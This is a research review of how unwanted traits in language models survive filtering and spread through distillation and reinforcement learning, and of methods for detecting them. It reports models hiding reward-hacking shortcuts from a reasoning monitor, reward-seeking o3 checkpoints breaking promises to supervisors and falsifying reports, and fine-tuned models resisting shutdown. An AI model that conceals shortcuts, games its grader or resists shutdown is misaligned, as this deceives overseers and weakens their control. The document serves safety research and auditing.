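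Negative emotion also persisted after filtering. The follow-up deleted every answer from Gemma 3 27B that a judge model had rated 1 or more out of 10 for negative emotion, and the student trained on the remaining answers still showed more negative emotion than a student of Llama did. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that the teacher hardly matters for this trait, though the scores were low (0.68 on average) and the student was Qwen instead of Gemini. A pre-trained model with a stronger tendency of its own could hide a small effect of the teacher.

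No one outside Google has confirmed the date confusion. The follow-up tested three Gemini models through the public interface, with 64 prompts each, and found no cases. The test may have been too small, or the trait may be rare in the released versions.

### Seven explanations

Google DeepMind's team began with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails. Three of them place the cause outside the answers:

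- Pre-training has fixed the trait so firmly that any fine-tuning data would produce it.
- The fine-tuning prompts never cover situations like the test, so the model falls back on habits from pre-training.
- Some prompts do harm whatever the answers are, as a dataset of nothing but trick questions might.

The swaps are evidence against all three for blackmail and date confusion, because the same pre-trained model and the same prompts gave different results when the answers changed. The second and third remain possible for negative emotion, and the difference between Gemini and Olmo on identical data suggests that pre-training has some influence.

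The fourth hypothesis is subliminal learning. The team considers it unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and the effect normally needs a shared base model. The results from students of Kimi and GLM, and from the follow-up, are stronger evidence against it for the same reason. This evidence rules out the strict form of the effect, seen with number lists. But in earlier work, selected preference data transferred traits between model families, so a trait might still be spread thinly across ordinary answers in a way no reader would notice. The censorship result looks a little like this, although general political answers may have carried that trait.

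Two further hypotheses come from the persona account, in which fine-tuning selects a character the model has already learned. In one, the student learns from the data that it is Gemini and then behaves as the web describes Gemini. The team doubts this because a single "Gemini-ness" variable should move all three traits together, but the traits moved separately. The follow-up tested the idea by deleting every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much negative emotion.

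In the other version, the student infers from the answers as a whole what kind of assistant wrote them, and that kind of assistant has the trait. This would explain why deleting the obvious examples has so little effect, because thousands of others are still evidence of the same kind of assistant. The last hypothesis is simpler: the data contains forms of the trait too mild for a filter to catch, and the student generalises from them to stronger ones.

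The team can't yet tell whether a persona or an accumulation of faint examples explains the traits. They regard the smooth rise of date confusion in the random mixtures as mild evidence for a persona, but accumulating faint examples would also produce a smooth rise. If faint examples are the cause, stricter filtering should help. In the follow-up, running the judge three times and deleting anything any pass flagged nearly doubled the deletions, but negative emotion only fell from 0.68 to 0.63. The examples responsible could still be too faint for the judge to flag. Rewriting the answers to well-chosen prompts works as a remedy in several cases, but developers still don't know which data points or properties carry the traits.

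A trait that survives one round of distillation may survive many. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes three lines of models in which each model was trained on number lists generated by the previous one. The first generation showed the original trait, a fondness for owls, in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%, while the untrained model never showed it in 300 answers. The reading from a probe of the models' activations fell less, to between 47% and 58% of its value in the original teacher, depending on the layer, so after ten generations the trait was easier to find in the activations than in the answers. Companies also train production models on outputs of earlier models, though not on number lists like these.

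### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can swap answers because supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of texts. Reinforcement learning has no such set, so a fault in the reward can teach a model something that no document contains.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a fault at Google. A penalty for shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4%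 at the end.

A small example shows why a penalty can do this. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, mentioning it loses half a point, and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns the full point, so training makes unmentioned shortcuts more likely than either alternative.

If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the number the model openly discussed fell by only about 10%, not 61%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. These figures are rough, because features of a solution are an imperfect sign of a shortcut, but they suggest that the model often still mentioned its shortcuts, using fewer of the telltale words.

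Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This comparison is the main evidence that the penalty caused the model to go quiet about shortcuts. The evidence is decent, though Google analysed an existing small run instead of planning an experiment. The run was not part of any production model. Outsiders can't check the percentages because they have neither the transcripts nor the rule that classified solutions as shortcuts.

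### Whose preferences does a model follow?

Reinforcement learning can also change the reason for a model's behaviour while the behaviour still looks correct. A model might do what its developers want only because the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards it. Watching the model won't reveal this as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to make a model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

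They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers feature f in a program, say double quotation marks, and another authority prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. None of the documents describes how a model behaves, so there is no behaviour to imitate. If R is the rate at which a copy uses f, the measure is

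Δ = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative)

where logit R = log[R / (1 − R)]. A positive Δ means that behaviour follows the grader more than the other authority.

The second authority is needed because models attribute one party's preferences to another. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain way of writing loops. It adopted that style, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law.

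The team applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the models' behaviour increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

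The most striking numbers came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke such promises at close to that 87% rate before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion didn't make it dishonest. It stopped breaking them when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same widening gap.

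Højmark and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning made the model more reward-seeking. They examined other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and found that none accounted for the trend. They also checked their method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks were also more sensitive to the grader than the models they were trained from. For one, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

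One weakness is the assumption that training on the documents changes only the intended beliefs. The team did not broadly compare the models' responses to unrelated prompts before and after training. Training on insecure code can make a model hostile, so training on millions of words about graders could also change a model in unplanned ways. Such side effects would more easily distort a single score than a trend across checkpoints.

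The evidence for the trend comes from one run of one model, and outsiders don't have the checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not replicate the effect. That may reflect a real difference between the two models' training. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the documents failed.

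### How reinforcement learning spreads a trait

Some researchers now treat the change of a model's traits in training much as biologists treat the change of gene frequencies. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of attempts and those attempts have an average advantage Ā, then

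dπ/dt = κη π Ā

where time t counts batches and the constant κη depends on the training recipe. Biologists call this the replicator equation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a new language model, applies it to reinforcement learning.

Suppose 1% of attempts use some trick and 90% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. The trick's average advantage, Ā, is then about 0.8. With κη at 0.1, its frequency at first doubles roughly every nine batches. If only 45% of the attempts with the trick succeeded, Ā would be negative and the trick would die out. A trick that the model never uses can't spread, and one that starts at 0.01% needs almost 60 more batches to reach 1%. A student that picks up a behaviour from its teacher already uses it some of the time, so reinforcement learning can amplify it. The research group Geodesic describes a similar effect of starting conditions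 in a toy model and calls it "rich-get-richer dynamics".

In the equation, Ā averages over all attempts that have the trait, so a trait can spread without earning the reward itself if it tends to accompany something else that does. If a model's most careful attempts also happened to be its gloomiest, training it for correct answers would make it gloomier.

Applied to the reward itself, the same rule gives a simple law. The average reward R is the sum of each attempt's probability times its reward r, so

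dR/dt = κη · average of r(r − R)/σ = κη σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. Progress is fastest when attempts vary most in quality, and it stops once they all score the same. The Beam team fitted κη on a single run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. Predictions and results had a correlation of 0.79. Using only measurements from before the first step, they also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

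Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, so researchers can test what have so far been mostly verbal arguments about them. The team checked the framework in several reinforcement learning set-ups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

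Simple arithmetic shows why variety could have this effect. If each of 1,000 batches adds 0.01 to the log-weight of any strategy that succeeds in it, then in a single environment a local skill and a general strategy both gain 10, and whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the batches are split evenly across ten environments, each local skill gets only 100 batches and gains 1, while the general strategy still gains 10. Its odds against each local skill improve by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, also finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. The arithmetic assumes that the general strategy's gains in one environment carry over fully to the others, but the experiments on narrow fine-tuning suggest that carry-over is usually partial.

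Even if reward-seeking does carry over, a model that tries to do what its users intend will also score well in every environment where the grader is accurate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking belongs to a family of motivations that training could favour equally, and that none of them is certain to arise. Inoculation prompts might keep the motivation to do what users intend competitive by making the rewarded behaviour something the user has asked for. Because these motivations produce the same attempts and earn the same rewards during training, selection doesn't favour one over another. Which one a model ends up with depends on how common each was at the start, and nobody outside a company can measure that without its checkpoints.

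## Can unexpected effects be predicted before training or found afterwards?

Developers usually discover the side effects of training by testing the finished model. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that Anthropic used this finding to improve the training of the next version. If developers could predict such effects, they could avoid training the flawed model. A reliable check on the finished model would at least catch the effects before release. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on preferences for animals, where they already know the right answer.

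### Predictions from the untrained model

If a student acquires its teacher's preference by learning a steering vector, the vector's effect on the original model should predict whether the preference will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. They added each animal's v_teacher, the average effect of the teacher's system prompt on the activations, to the original model and recorded how often it named the animal. They also trained a student on each teacher's number lists and recorded how often the student named that teacher's animal. The two rates correlated at 0.752 in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering also predicted transfer in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B.

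The prediction can be wrong in both directions. The peacock vector worked well on the original model, but students needed more than two passes through the data to acquire the preference. After ten passes, they named peacocks about as often as the steered model did. Steering never made the model name rabbits or frogs, yet Feng and colleagues later passed on both preferences with different training settings. Steering shows how a vector can affect a model, but whether a student learns the vector also depends on the training run.

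The test also requires a suspected trait, because v_teacher comes from the teacher's system prompt. A developer with number lists from an unknown source could test many animals. This would show which preferences the model might pick up, but not which ones the lists contain, because the test doesn't use the lists.

Zhang and colleagues made a more detailed prediction, of how harmful a model's answer to each question would be after narrow training on bad data. They took the original model's activation aᵢ for question i and measured how strongly it pointed along each of 150 random directions dⱼ:

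vᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · dⱼ)²

They then fitted a linear model that predicts each answer's score from these 150 numbers, with a penalty that sets many of the coefficients to zero. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fit, so the original model's activations contain information about which questions are vulnerable. But the fit uses scores from the fine-tuned model, so someone has to train that model and grade many of its answers first. A developer therefore can't use this method to check whether a new dataset is safe before training on it.

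### Forecasts from reading the data

The most direct way to predict a dataset's effects is to read it and guess. Ye and colleagues' search program produced 6,575 datasets, each meant to bring out one of eight behaviours. The team asked 25 machine learning researchers to look through a sample of 64 datasets and choose from a list the behaviour each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

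Both figures overstate how well the forecasters did, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours and the team accepted any of them as correct. Random guessing would have been right half the time. One behaviour, resisting shutdown, appeared after training on 67% of the datasets, so giving that answer every time would probably have beaten the researchers. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning merely made the model more willing to discuss shutdown instead of giving a standard disclaimer. When the team counted only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to cause, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. No forecaster could be right every time, because some datasets did not produce their effect when the team trained on them again.

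In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen (2026) instead asked forecasters for the probability that training a particular model on a particular dataset would meaningfully increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. Leading models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. Chen's method did well above chance and beat a simple forecaster that could see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data, but Chen doesn't yet consider it reliable enough for choosing which data to keep. The leading models' poor results may conflict less with Ye and colleagues' figures than they seem to, because participants in Ye's study knew that every dataset had an effect and only had to say which one.

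Some methods predict a rate instead of a probability. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicted Qwen2.5 32B would favour pandas in 23.2% of cases after training on a dataset with a hidden preference for them. The actual figure was 63.4%, so the prediction was far too low, but searches for suspicious keywords or related meanings predicted 0%. The method also takes much less computing time than a trial run. On Qwen3 14B, the panda prediction took 449 seconds on one processor, while LoRA training took 2,519.

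### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Number lists defeat ordinary reading, but they may still contain enough information to reconstruct the system prompt behind them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* gives an argument for this. Suppose a teacher with the system prompt s* wrote the replies. Freeze the original model's weights and ask which system prompt s makes those replies most likely. With unlimited data, the loss for a prompt s is

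L(s) = average over x of { H[ p(· | x, s*) ] + KL[ p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) ] }

The first term, H, is the randomness of the teacher's replies, which doesn't depend on s. The second, KL, measures how far the replies under s differ from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero when s is the true prompt. So no other prompt can fit the data better, and under mild conditions none fits equally well. The proof assumes that nobody filtered the replies and that the teacher sampled from its full distribution. Real experiments often don't meet these assumptions.

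Finding the best prompt is hard because there are so many possible texts. The study's method, SALVE, starts with a "soft prompt", 128 adjustable vectors that replace the words of the system prompt. Gradient descent tunes these vectors to make the number lists as likely as possible. SALVE then has the model repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences. The model often produces a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 64 possible next sentences, tests them on 256 training examples, and keeps the four best texts.

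The team ran SALVE five times on each of four datasets, which came from Qwen2.5 7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The table compares SALVE's prompts with the real prompts, Qwen's default prompt, and the output of GBDA, a search method that often produces gibberish.

| System prompt | Loss on the number lists | Recovered prompts that name the animal | Answers that name the animal under this prompt |
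|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Qwen default | 0.516 | – | 5% |

An older method that, like SALVE, asks the model to put a soft prompt into words named the animal in 17 of 20 runs. Seven methods without that step, including GBDA, never named it. SALVE's success therefore depends on the model's ability to put vectors into words, an ability nobody understands well. GBDA's gibberish explained the number lists nearly as well as SALVE's sentences but had little effect on the model's favourite animal, so a prompt can imitate the teacher's numbers without producing the teacher's preference.

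SALVE requires neither a suspected trait nor a student that has acquired one. It recovered the animal from lists that barely changed the behaviour of Llama 3 students. Those students did acquire the preference when the team added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt in both training and testing, or when it trained only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. A dataset that is harmless in one training run may therefore cause harm in another.

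The method also worked on ordinary preference data. The team used the log-linear score to select 25,000 pairs that would make a model sycophantic or malicious, and ran SALVE three times with each of five student models. Another language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how the student's behaviour would change. For almost every student, at least one of the three prompts led to mostly correct guesses. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did. One prompt from the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by an unrelated warning about carbs, so readers can't assume that every detail of a prompt reflects the data. The team tested only datasets it had built to have a hidden effect, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a mixed dataset.

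### Gradients on the data

Hadley and Gultepe looked for the trait in what the data would do to the original model. They fed number lists to the model and computed, at one layer, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream h:

ḡ = average of ∇ₕL

The vector ḡ shows how the activations would have to change to make the numbers more or less likely. If the teacher wrote the numbers with a steering vector added to its activations, ḡ should be related to that steering vector. In Gemma 2B, the gradient from each animal's dataset matched that animal's steering vector better than it matched those of other animals, and steering with the gradient moderately raised the preference for the animal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the match was weaker, and steering with the gradient had no clear effect.

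When the teacher had a system prompt, the gradients revealed nothing in either model. The activations from reading the lists revealed nothing even when the teacher was steered, which fits the earlier finding that models can't detect the trait with the lists in their context. Hadley and Gultepe had the right steering vectors for comparison, and say they would probably not have recognised the animals without them. Gradient auditing therefore works in a narrow case, when the auditor already has a short list of traits to check for.

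### Comparing activations before and after training

A developer who has a trained model but not its data can compare it with the original. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

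δⱼ = average of [ h_trained,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ ]

They read this difference, δ, in two ways. In the first, they insert δ into the model's activations on a simple prompt and record which words the model then predicts. In the second, they add a multiple of δ to the trained model while it answers everyday requests. They tried the second method on a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from number lists. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cosy coffee for cat lovers.

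The team gave these activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. GPT-5 could also try five prompts on the models, and it identified the general subject for 91% of them. Without the activation results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

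Only one of the 33 models came from subliminal learning. Most of the others were trained on bad advice or on documents containing false facts, and such data has a clear subject. Hadley and Gultepe used a simpler method to interpret the activation changes in their own students. It produced words such as "Cats" for students of steered teachers, but unrelated words for most students of prompted teachers. The success with the cat student may therefore not extend to students of other prompted teachers.

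### Does ordinary training leave such clear traces?

Minder and colleagues raise a more general objection to their own result, which is that they think the traces come from overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the text. When they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with its value in the original model, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of three models, it also got better at predicting ordinary text.

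If that is right, more varied data should weaken the traces. The team added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also made the models, most of all Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces. The broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace that the method could detect.

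Gemini's unwanted traits, which survived the deletion of the most relevant examples, came from a broad mixture of fine-tuning data. The traces seem to be faintest after this kind of training, so a high success rate on narrow experimental models is a poor guide to how well the method would work on a production model like Gemini. The same problem applies to other methods that researchers have tried only on narrow training. SALVE has passed one relevant test, since it could still recover prompts from subliminal data mixed with unrelated data.

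### Reading the trait from the weights

Amjith and colleagues went a step further and identified a student's trait without running the student at all. Their "weight lens" uses only the student's LoRA update and the original model. For each candidate word w, they computed a direction τ_w by taking the original model's activations for short phrases such as "This is a cat" and subtracting the average for other words. They then gave the word the score

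s(w) = Σₘ | τ_wᵀ ΔWₘ |²

where ΔWₘ is the update to a matrix m that writes to the residual stream. The score measures how strongly the update can push the residual stream towards the word, added up over all layers.

They scored 12,688 English words for each of 30 students that had learned an animal or a colour from number lists. The trait's name ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, a closely related word ranked first, which was "kitten" for all five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. The lens also worked on art styles and patterns, ranking the right name first for seven of eight students. In another test, it put most traits first even in students with LoRA ranks of 64 and 256.

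The lens ranks some word first even for a student without a trait, so a student's top score needs a baseline. Amjith and colleagues scored ten students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, then checked how far each tested student's top score stood out from the scores of those ten. With the full word list, this perfectly separated students with a trait from neutral students. A developer would also have to train neutral students, which takes far more compute than calculating the score.

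The same study also compared the word directions with changes in activations instead of weights. Generic words such as "awesome" ranked highest until the team compared each student with students that had other traits, so weights seem to give a cleaner signal in this study. But all of these students came from one model, were trained with LoRA and learned from a prompted teacher, and every trait was a simple, named concept. A tendency to agree with users or to cheat on tests might not match the direction of any word.

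### What sampled answers miss

Asking a model questions and counting its answers can miss an effect completely under the usual sampling settings, even though it seems simpler and safer than these methods. By default, Qwen2.5 samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. Suppose a model's most likely answers to a question about animals are dogs (45%), dolphins (25%), elephants (15%) and cats (10%). The first three add up to 85%, so the model never answers "cats". Training could have raised the probability of "cats" from 0.1% to 10% without the model ever giving that answer.

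Something similar happened in the full fine-tuning run. For a thousand steps, the student hardly ever named cats, even though the probability of "cat" was rising. The researchers saw the rise only because they also gave the student the beginnings of answers, such as "I would be a", and measured the probability that the next word would be "cat". Anyone who tested only the student's answers at step 900 would have concluded that it did not have the trait.

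Even without a cut-off, samples can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something in 1% of its answers, a test with 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing it. Some students show a preference only when the system prompt contains the same name as in training, so tests with other prompts can miss it too.

Reading probabilities directly helps, but the tester still has to know which word to look up. Ranking all the candidates by how much their probability rose often puts the wrong one first. When Amjith and colleagues tried this on their 30 students, with 30 possible answers for each, related answers often gained more than the trait did, such as "hawk" in students of eagle-loving teachers. When the rise was measured against the original model, the right answer came first for only five students on one version of the ranking and seven on another, compared with 25 for the weight lens.

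### Which check suits which trait?

The methods differ most in what a developer must already have. "Original" in the table means the weights of the model before fine-tuning.

| Method | Suspected trait? | Training data? | Model weights? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the untrained model | Yes | No | Original | 16 animals in three models |
| Activations for test questions | Yes | No | Original, plus scores from a trained model | Harmful answers after narrow training |
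| A language model reads the data | A list of eight | Yes | No | 64 small datasets |
| Prompt recovery (SALVE) | No | Yes | Original | Number lists for four animals, selected preference data |
| Mean gradients | Yes | Yes | Original | Steered and prompted teachers in two models |
| Activation comparison | No | No | Original and trained | 33 narrowly trained models |
| Weight lens | A list of words | No | Original and trained | LoRA students of one model |
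| Sampled answers | Yes | No | No | Most fine-tuning experiments |

Madl argued in June 2026 that no such method can be right for every trait, because which checks can work depends on the part of the network that carries the trait. For example, the cosine that predicts transfer well in the small digit network is the wrong check for a preference that passes through related words in a language model's output matrix. It was no better than chance in Qwen. It correlated with transfer in another model family, but Madl doesn't trust it there either, because this kind of transfer doesn't depend on shared starting weights.

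Madl therefore argues that a check should do more than correlate with transfer. It should measure something the transfer depends on and have a fixed threshold with a known rate of misses, including for new traits and new models. No check that Madl ran before training met that standard in a language model. Unexpected changes involving single words are easier to detect after training. Madl released a tool that compares a student with its original model, flags words whose probability has risen abnormally, and tests whether related words are responsible. If they are, the tool can edit the output matrix to remove the effect with almost no downside.

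Sycophancy, which the inner layers carry, was the hardest trait to detect. No single word reveals it, and all four of Madl's audits missed it in two model families. SALVE later detected sycophancy in selected preference data, which suggests that some checks can detect such traits. But a system prompt had guided that selection, so there was a prompt to recover, whereas Madl's teacher had acquired its sycophancy through fine-tuning. For behaviour like this, Madl recommends controlling where the teacher and its data come from, since a clean result from a check on the finished student would be weak evidence that the trait is absent.
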